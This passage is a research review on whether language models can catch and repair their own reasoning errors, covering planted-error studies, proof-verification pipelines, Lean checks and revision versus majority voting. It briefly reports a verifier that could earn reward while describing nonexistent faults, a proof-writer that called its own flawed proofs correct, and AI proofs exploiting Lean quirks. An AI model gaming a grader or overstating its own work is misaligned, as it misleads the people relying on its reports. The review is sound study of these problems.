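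The ability to solve the problem seems to matter more. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over a trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model after an interruption. The small model recovered on 67.1% when it took over a trace from QwQ-32B, about the same as with its own traces.

### Why the planted-error results differ

The numbers behind Tsui's "blind spot" and Silver and colleagues' "robust" recovery are close, although the two descriptions sound like opposite findings. Both experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on GSM8K problems. Llama recovered in 27.5% of Tsui's cases and reached 43.1% accuracy in Silver and colleagues' experiment. For Qwen, the figures were 58.0% and 41.8%.

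In both experiments, most of the reasoning models recovered much better. Tsui tested Qwen3-14B with thinking off and on, and its average over the three sets rose from 12.1% to 84.3%. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Only 5% to 10% of the answers in ordinary instruction datasets contain a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on", whereas nearly all the answers in two large collections written by reasoning models do.

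The choice of problems probably explains much of the near-perfect recovery in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. They kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so that any failure would be due to the intervention. This control is sensible, but it means the models could usually solve the problem again after the intervention. The result can't show how well they would recover on problems they usually fail.

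Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty directly by planting errors in Gemma-2-9B's correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

| | Accuracy before the error | Wrong answer after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
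| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of error differed between GSM8K and the other two sets, but the pattern also holds for errors of the same type. Changes to numbers and operators led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. A missed error therefore seems more likely to cause a wrong answer on harder tasks, even among problems the model can solve.

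On GSM8K, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the planted error in 94.5% of cases and explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6%, so the low figure there does not mean that it was good at correcting errors. Ignoring an error is hard to distinguish from correcting it. Across the three sets, rewording the instructions to the model that classified the recoveries changed the share counted as ignoring the error from 4.0% to 89.2%. The share of wrong answers did not depend on that classification.

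Even so, the results for Gemma 2 on GSM8K conflict. The 9-billion-parameter model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of Jia and Mu's cases, while the 27-billion-parameter version got 87.9% wrong in Silver and colleagues' experiment. The main reason may be the kind of edit. Jia and Mu changed a single number or operator, which can leave the result of the step intact. If "4 + 2 = 6" becomes "4 + 7 = 6", a model that carries the 6 forward still has the correct value. In the Eliza example, by contrast, Llama 3.1 405B changed the meaning of the problem, which led to the wrong overtime rate.

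Silver and colleagues' results also go against the trend with difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B kept 45% of its original accuracy on GSM8K and 70% on the harder MATH-500. One possible reason is that 100 tokens cover much of a short GSM8K solution but only the opening of a longer MATH-500 solution, so the model has more room to recover.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. The clearest evidence of this is in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), in which Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

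The planted errors closely matched real ones. For each model, the researchers collected 100 natural multiplication errors and drew 10,000 planted alternatives for each error. The exact natural error appeared among them at least 95% of the time.

They then gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and others were natural, made by the same base model after training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 noticed 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

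A model can catch planted errors and still miss its own. A planted error is usually in a step that the model would have got right, so it differs from what the model would have written. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so if the model repeats that calculation as a check, it is likely to get the same wrong result.

The experiment used small models on two narrow tasks, and their training differed greatly from that of current reasoning models, which are trained on their own errors. Still, it gives good reason to treat recovery from planted errors as an optimistic estimate of recovery from a model's own errors. Tsui's competition problems contain real errors, but another model made them, so they may not be the kind that the tested model tends to miss.

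Some planted errors may not be errors. Von Recum and colleagues illustrate their wrong steps with a problem in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step is that the new number equals 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true, and the answer is 64. If many of the planted steps were like this, recovery would look better than it was.

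### Finding the first wrong step

After a model detects an error, it has to find the step to restart from. Reasoning models have become much better at this. Von Recum and colleagues tested several models on BIG-Bench Mistake, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a given solution. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | GPT-4 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
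| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 35.8 | 66.7 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 25.0 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 86.8 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 29.2 | 53.2 | 64.3 |

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests whether finding the error leads to a better repair. Its method, Thought-ICS, makes a model write one complete step at a time. If a verifier rejects the answer, the model identifies the first wrong step. The system then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The researchers tested the method on six sets of problems, using eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

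With an oracle, a verifier that has access to the right answer, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Like other gains measured with an answer key, this increase greatly overstates what a deployed system could achieve. Some of it also came from better first answers.

Comparing Thought-ICS with ordinary reasoning traces is more informative, because both versions had the oracle. With ordinary traces, the model had to quote the faulty passage instead of naming a numbered step, and accuracy rose less. Only 30% to 45% of the cuts in these traces removed the first error, compared with 60% to 80% for Thought-ICS. Most of the other cuts came too late and left the first error in place.

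The reference location of the first error was uncertain. Three other models identified it, and they agreed on the exact step in only 51% of the Thought-ICS solutions.

Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when they restarted from a point before their first error as when they restarted after it. Some of this difference may arise because models are more likely to find their first error, and so restart before it, on easier problems. Restarting the same solution from both points would show how much of the difference is due to the restart point.

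### Thought-ICS without an oracle

When the models had to verify their own answers, revision lowered accuracy overall, as noted in the previous section. The researchers tried a single check and three ways of combining nine checks. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over models and problems. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the baseline accuracy above which revision lowers accuracy.

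| Rule for revising | Errors detected | False alarms | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (γ) | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check rejects | 68.3 | 33.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 36 |
| Any of nine rejects | 94.6 | 69.1 | 8.1 | 21.4 | 27 |
| Most of nine reject | 70.2 | 30.1 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 33 |
| All nine reject | 34.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 37 |

Changing the rule mostly reduced missed errors but added false alarms. The same tradeoff arises in systems that check a proof several times. None of the rules would help a model that was right more than about 37% of the time.

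Detecting more errors did little to increase the number fixed. With the strictest rule, the verifier flagged 94.6% of wrong answers, but only 8.1% of them ended up right. False alarms probably also contributed, because a repaired answer has to pass the same verifier, and a verifier that rejects most right answers will often send a correct repair back for another rewrite.

How a run ended was a useful warning that the process might have spoiled a right answer. When the verifier eventually accepted an answer, the process had spoiled 2.5% of right answers and fixed 6.4% of wrong ones. When the verifier rejected an answer but the model could not find a wrong step, the figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. When the run reached its limit without an accepted answer, they were 77.4% and 5.4%.

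The researchers therefore added a safeguard that returns the first answer in the last two cases. This turned the overall loss into a small gain and did better than Self-Refine for seven of the eight models. They chose the rule after seeing which endings did the most damage, so a test on new problems would be stronger evidence. The safeguard also can't help when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, because the process then appears to end normally.

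### The visible error and the original one

A check can find a real inconsistency but attribute it to the wrong step. Suppose an early step assumes without justification that a number is even, and a later step gives it an odd value. A checker that reads the steps in order may accept the assumption and reject the later step, so the repair would leave the assumption in place.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method for tracing such errors to their source. PRO checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the step after it. If the first check passes and the second fails, PRO divides the two steps into smaller ones and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources, rewrites each one, and uses the effects to help decide which step caused the problem.

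PRO's advantage over a method that only checks forwards grew with the length of the argument. On an arithmetic task in which each step depends on earlier ones, both methods found nearly all the errors at the shallowest depth. At the greatest depth, PRO found 56.5% and the forward method 46.6%. This fits the idea that an error can spread further in a longer argument before it becomes visible, although the paper doesn't directly count how often the visible error differs from the original.

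The gains were smaller on ordinary GSM8K solutions, where people had marked the first error. PRO found between 0 and 5.8 percentage points more of the first errors than the forward method, depending on the model that ran it. The gains were larger on medical reasoning, where the researchers had planted the errors, but PRO also rejected more correct solutions there. The table shows the change from the forward method to PRO, in percent.

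| Model running the check | First error found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6 → 40.0 | 18.2 → 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9 → 38.2 | 19.6 → 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8 → 42.2 | 40.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.4 → 27.1 | 11.6 → 13.3 |

Wang and colleagues did not repair the solutions, so the effect on final accuracy is unknown, but it would depend heavily on how many solutions were right to begin with. If the Qwen2.5-32B rates applied to 1,000 medical solutions and 900 were right, PRO would find the source of about 12 more errors than the forward method but raise about 96 more false alarms. If 400 were right, it would find the source of about 75 more errors and raise about 43 more false alarms.

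## Checking and rewriting olympiad proofs

When nearly every first draft is wrong, few right answers can be lost to false alarms. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, revision raises accuracy as long as its correction rate is more than a nineteenth of its corruption rate. Proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, are close to this case and provide the strongest evidence that revision helps on very hard problems.

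### The IMO 2025 pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop in which one model writes, checks and rewrites a proof without web search, code or other tools. They released the first version in July 2025, the month of the competition. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a first solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to present a partial result rather than guess.
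2. The model reviews and improves its solution.
3. The same model, now prompted as a grader, goes through the solution step by step and reports its faults without trying to fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model rewrites the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

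The report sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, that would give 2 > 3. The grader then skips everything that depends on the error but still checks the independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. The grader assumes the step is true and checks the rest of the proof.

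The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, enough for a gold medal. MathArena, a project that has experts mark models' competition proofs, had tested the same models without the pipeline. In that test, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one to submit.

| | Best of 32 unrefined solutions | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% of points | 5 of 6 problems |
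| Grok-4 | 21.4% of points | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% of points | 5 of 6 problems |

(The paper gives the pipeline's accuracy as 85.7%. Five out of six is 83.3%, but 85.7% would match 36 of the 42 available points.)

The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline "some number of times" on each problem and don't say how many, so it may have used far more computation than 32 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also limited to 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them up on its first solution. Step 2 gave it another 32,768, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking rather than from finding mistakes. Comparing the full pipeline with its first two steps alone would show how much the checks add.

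The paper includes the full proofs, but its main text doesn't name an outside grader. In the earliest experiments, the prompts also contained hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. Huang and Yang later solved both without hints, using more computation.

A test on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, resolves some of these doubts. MathArena ran the public code itself, on problems that appeared after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% on its own, which would have placed it third and 92nd among 434 human contestants. The extra computation may still explain part of the difference.

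The loop didn't help with Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid except for one square in each row and column. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline's answer was 4,048 instead of 2,112. Its proof wrongly assumed that no tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. The other two models also failed.

### Five checks with the same blind spot

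Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier was wrong. They report from experience that it seldom missed a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. Extra runs would help less if the verifier tends to miss the same errors each time.

Suppose a model checks each flawed proof five times, and each check misses the error 30% of the time. If the checks make mistakes independently, all five miss the error 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. But the same model is reading the same proof each time, so the mistakes may not be independent. Suppose instead that the model never detects the error in a quarter of flawed proofs, and that each check has a 1 in 15 chance of missing the error in the rest. A single check still misses 30% of errors, but all five now miss about 25%, roughly 100 times as many as when the mistakes were independent.

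Repeating the check also rejects more correct proofs. If each check independently has a 10% chance of marking a correct proof as wrong, only 59% of correct proofs (0.9⁵) pass all five. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts, only 10 of them correct, for a very hard problem.

| | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 297 |
| Five checks, independent mistakes | about 6 | about 2 |
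| Five checks, a quarter of errors always missed | about 6 | about 248 |

About 70% of the accepted proofs are right when the checks' mistakes are independent, but only about 2% are right with the shared blind spot, even though each check is just as accurate on average.

Tests of repeated checking suggest that checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, check each proof up to 64 times. They set the number of votes needed to reject a proof so that at most 5% of correct proofs were rejected. On research-level problems from the First Proof set, 16 checks and 64 checks both caught 35.6% of wrong proofs. On problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, the share fell from 41.4% with 16 checks to 39.7% with 64. More votes gave a better estimate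 of how often the model objected to a proof, but didn't help it find the errors it tended to miss.

A stricter rule, used in the IMO pipeline, rejects a proof if any check finds a fault. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes repeated checking of this kind as the mainstream approach. With 16 checks, the rule rejected more than 10% of correct proofs on two of the three test sets used by Nie and colleagues, for both models they tried. If the 16 checks were independent, each could wrongly reject only about 0.7% of correct proofs for the combined rate to stay within 10%.

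In a rewriting loop, a correct proof is not necessarily lost when the checker wrongly reports an error. Step 4 of the IMO pipeline may remove the complaint, and a model that disagrees with a complaint can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The false alarm then adds another round, with another chance of damaging the correct proof.

Splitting the checking into two different steps seems to help more than repeating the same check. In OSVerify, Nie and colleagues' method, one step searches the proof and its parts for possible errors, and another judges whether each suspected error is real and serious. With false alarms limited to 5%, OSVerify raised the share of wrong proofs caught from 38.4% to 70.4% on the Putnam problems and from 35.9% to 58.0% on First Proof. Nie and colleagues set these limits using the test proofs themselves, which inflates both methods' results. With a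 limit set on separate Putnam proofs, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and only two of 50 right ones.

### How DeepSeek trained its verifier

The IMO pipeline used general models with a grading prompt. In November 2025, DeepSeek released *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model trained to grade proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the grading model for scores close to the mathematicians'.

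A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while describing a fault that wasn't there. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's written reports too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the reports, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Part of the rise may reflect the verifier's training to score well with the same model that graded it.

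The proof-writing model needed a similar correction. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults and 0 if the model calls it perfect.

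One test of revision used 31 problems from the IMO Shortlist 2024, the list of candidates for that year's competition. For each problem, a model ran 32 independent threads. In each thread, it wrote a proof and assessed it, then rewrote it until it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit on the number of versions. Raising that limit from one (no revision) to eight substantially improved the average score of the final proofs. Choosing the proof that the model rated highest among the 32 threads gave a much higher score than the average thread.

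All these scores come from a majority vote over 32 reports by DeepSeek's own final verifier, whereas mathematicians graded the contest proofs. For the contests, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs and rewrote each one eight times, using a different report from its checks each time, which produced 512 new proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

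This search solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. If each check had even a 1% chance of rejecting a correct proof, only about 53% of correct proofs would pass 64 independent checks, so the verifier must have been very consistent on these proofs.

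The experts confirmed that the whole system can write correct proofs. But they didn't grade unrevised proofs from the same contests, so their marks can't show how much revision contributed.

### Can a model grade the improvement?

Revision can raise a model-assigned score without producing any new correct proofs. Suppose 10 of 100 first proofs are correct, and the verifier passes all 10 plus 20% of the 90 wrong ones, for a total of 28. If rewriting only makes the errors harder to see, and the verifier then passes 40% of the wrong proofs, the total rises to 46.

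The risk is greater when the verifier has also guided the rewriting. DeepSeek started its proof writer from the verifier's weights and trained it to get high scores from the verifier, so the two could miss the same errors. Agreement between the writer's self-assessment and the verifier's score is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Models also still agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People had inserted errors worth a known number of points into the solutions. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, two human graders reached 0.76, and no model matched that. On a scale from 0 to 7, the two graders gave the same mark only 58% of the time.

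Human grades can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined another set of expert-labelled proofs and found that five of the 42 marked as valid were invalid.

DeepSeek's proofs probably did improve over eight versions, since experts confirmed many of the proofs its verifier accepted. How much they improved is less certain. Mathematicians could settle both questions by marking a random sample of first and final proofs without being told which was which.

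### Revision on research problems in 2026

By early 2026, researchers were using similar loops on unsolved problems. Google DeepMind's Aletheia generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that it solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions to the first ten First Proof problems. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) used separate agents for planning, proving and checking on 18 research projects. Five led to original results that experts considered solid contributions.

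Liu also compares models with and without the loop. This comparison is needed because success counts alone can't show what the loop adds. In Rethlas, the simplest of the three systems in the table, one agent writes a proof and keeps its notes from round to round. A verifier starts fresh each round and sees only the proof and its references. This separation may help with the blind spot that Tsui measured for errors in a model's own output.

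| Problem | Model alone | With a system of agents |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about polynomials of matroids, which generalise linear independence | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in about 5 hours |
| Constructing "tangent classes" for matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
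| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in geometry | GPT-6 Astra Pro: no solution, even with expert guidance | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in about 20 hours |

The contrast is impressive, but Liu helped build these systems and selected the cases. The systems also do much more than revise. Rethlas can search 8.5 million published mathematical statements, and Danus and Pharos run several workers in parallel. Rethlas's loop failed on the third problem, where its own verifier rejected all three drafts.

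Danus solved that problem by building a network of small results, each accepted by a verifier. It proved 3,157 of them and needed 499 for the main theorem. A proof that depends on so many results requires a very accurate verifier. If each accepted result independently had a 99.8% chance of being right, the chance that all 499 were right would be only about 37%. Liu reports that Danus's verifier occasionally accepted errors.

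The Rethlas proof about algebraic groups also had a small fault. The system had to quote in full any theorem it cited, but the one it needed was in a copyrighted book. It cited a survey instead, and the theorem there did not contain the required statement.

Some errors survive many reviews. Three mathematicians used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. An early draft contained a mistake that 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models missed. If each round independently had a 30% chance of missing it, all 12 would miss it about once in two million cases. OSVerify found the mistake. It also found errors that OpenAI's internal models had missed in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the errors, though the main conclusions still held after correction.

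### What a Lean check settles

Lean is a formal language that replaces the model's judgment with a mechanical check. Definitions, statements and proofs are all written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference, so persuasive wording can't hide a false step. A model can use Lean's error messages to repair a proof, but this relies on outside feedback, so it isn't intrinsic self-correction.

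Such a checker makes repeated attempts much more useful, because the kernel will identify a valid proof even if the model writes only one in many attempts. A verifier that misses some errors might accept a wrong proof first.

A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code. People still have to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and Lean would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because a model could prove it without proving the intended theorem.

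In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem.

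Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena notes that the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works.

A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is right, because a model may change the argument as it translates it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A formal check can therefore confirm a theorem without confirming that the model repaired its original reasoning.

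The code can also contain extra assumptions or exploit quirks of Lean. Rute (2025) warned that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, though he said AI proofs that exploit such quirks had so far been rare. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, guards against both problems. It takes the theorem statement from a separate file, allows only listed axioms and can check the proof with a second kernel.

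Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that affected the soundness of its checks. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a wager that, within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and experts will take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Either a bug or a subtly wrong statement would count as the flaw.

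## Revision against repeated sampling at equal cost

A model that revises its answer writes more text, and that alone can raise accuracy. Three rounds of Self-Refine call the model seven times, for a first answer, three critiques and three rewrites. Even if the last answer is right more often than the first, a majority vote over seven independent attempts might have done better.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a test, and seven calls of revision raise its accuracy to 68%. A majority vote over seven attempts would be right about 71% of the time even if all the wrong attempts gave the same answer, and more often if they gave different answers.

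### Matching the cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison for seven methods, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The questions were 150 from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, and no method had access to the right answers. The methods were:

- a single step-by-step attempt
- Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan first
- Self-Refine, with three rounds
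- Reflexion, in which the model judges its answer and retries if it thinks the answer is wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times
- best-of-eight, in which the model picks one of its own eight attempts
- a debate between three copies of the model

The largest model ran only four of these (the single attempt, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-eight), which makes 36 comparisons in all.

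Mirzaei counted every token the model wrote, including critiques and judgements. For the baseline, each model made 16 attempts at each question. Mirzaei then repeatedly drew smaller groups from those 16 to calculate the average accuracy and token count of a vote over one, two, three, four, six, eight, 12 or 16 attempts. These points form a curve of accuracy against tokens, and a method is worth its tokens only if it lies above the curve.

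Self-Refine used an average of 2,627 tokens per MATH-500 problem with the 7B model, as many as 4.9 single attempts at 536 tokens each. This is less than its seven calls would suggest, probably because the prompt asked for brief critiques. Mirzaei estimated the accuracy of voting with 4.9 attempts by interpolating linearly between the results for four and six, which gave 73.0%. Self-Refine scored 66.7%. The interpolation slightly underestimates voting, because accuracy rises more slowly as attempts are added, so any bias favours Self-Refine.

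### No method beat the vote

No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Repeated sampling reliably beat the other method in ten, after a correction for testing several methods in each setting, and two of those results remained reliable under a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons. The three methods that always have the model inspect its own output (Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-eight) scored below the vote over repeated samples in all 18 of their comparisons.

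Mirzaei formed that group of three after seeing the results, so the clean split is weaker evidence. But the group chosen in advance, which had debate instead of best-of-eight, also scored below the vote in all 16 of its comparisons.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the two methods that rewrite answers.

| | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
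|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single attempt. Both ran with randomness switched off, so they probably started from the same answers, and three rounds of criticism then produced no net change. Self-Refine therefore lost to the vote mainly because the vote improved on a single attempt. Forced Reflexion lowered accuracy somewhat. At 7B, the two methods trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points, so they did not catch up as the models grew.

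With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points. For Self-Refine, though, the 95% intervals include no benefit above 0.1 points in any setting. These intervals don't account for randomness in the sampled attempts, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Self-Refine did not beat voting on harder problems either. With the 1.5B model on MATH-500, it trailed voting by 3.2 points on the two easiest levels, 9.4 on the middle level and 6.5 on the two hardest. These groups had only 30 to 82 problems each.

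The limit of 1,024 tokens per call helped the vote. It cut off some long solutions, and a vote needs only some of its attempts to finish, while a single unfinished answer counts as wrong. On the 109 MATH-500 problems for which every 7B method and attempt gave a readable answer, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically clear. Best-of-eight went from 2.4 points below the vote to 2.7 above it. These problems were easier than average, so it is unclear which set of results gives the fairer comparison.

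### A retry that never happened

With Reflexion in its original form, the 1.5B model never reflected or retried, because it marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions across the two tests. Reflexion's score of 74.0% on GSM8K, 3.9 points above the vote at equal compute, was therefore the score of a single attempt, which is also why it used little compute. When Mirzaei forced the retries, accuracy fell to 5.0 points below the vote on GSM8K and 9.0 points below on MATH-500.

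With the same code, the 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. If a method determines when to revise, experiments on it should therefore report how often it did so.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test, because Mirzaei could take a majority vote over the same eight attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, vote |
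|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The gap nearly closed at 7B, and what remained could be due to chance. It narrowed mostly because the 7B model chose the same answer as the vote on all but eight GSM8K questions and 24 MATH-500 questions. The published percentages imply that, where they differed, exactly one of the two choices was right on five GSM8K questions, with the model right on one, and on six MATH-500 questions, with the model right on two.

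Newer models may judge slightly better. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five low-cost reasoning models picked one of their own three answers to mathematics problems. Their picks were right in 186 of 292 cases, compared with 182 for a vote over the same answers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A trained verifier can improve accuracy, but it takes much more computation than voting. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B with a trained verifier needed eight times as much computation as voting to match voting's accuracy on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

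### Overriding a vote of 16

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) started with the majority-vote answer and looked for good reasons to change it. They tested three open reasoning models (an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) on 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions.

A vote over 16 attempts was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one attempt was right in 87.7%. A perfect judge choosing among the attempts could have improved on the vote by 9.3 points. But when the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the attempts just 43% of the time, so most of the errors could be fixed only by generating a new answer.

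Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and replaced the answer chosen by the vote only if enough of these agreed on a different one. In one version, the same model made eight more attempts. In another, it wrote eight programs to calculate the answer, and the researchers ran them. The table gives the results per 100 cases.

| Agreement required | More attempts, net gain | Programs, wrong to right | Programs, right to wrong |
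|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 0.74 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.15 | 2.59 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 |

More attempts by the same model rarely changed the vote. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts agreed on a different answer only 4.5% of the time and on the same wrong answer 30.8% of the time. Usually the attempts split among several answers. The model made the new attempts without seeing the earlier ones, so the result shows that the vote was stable but doesn't show that a model can't correct an answer it has read.

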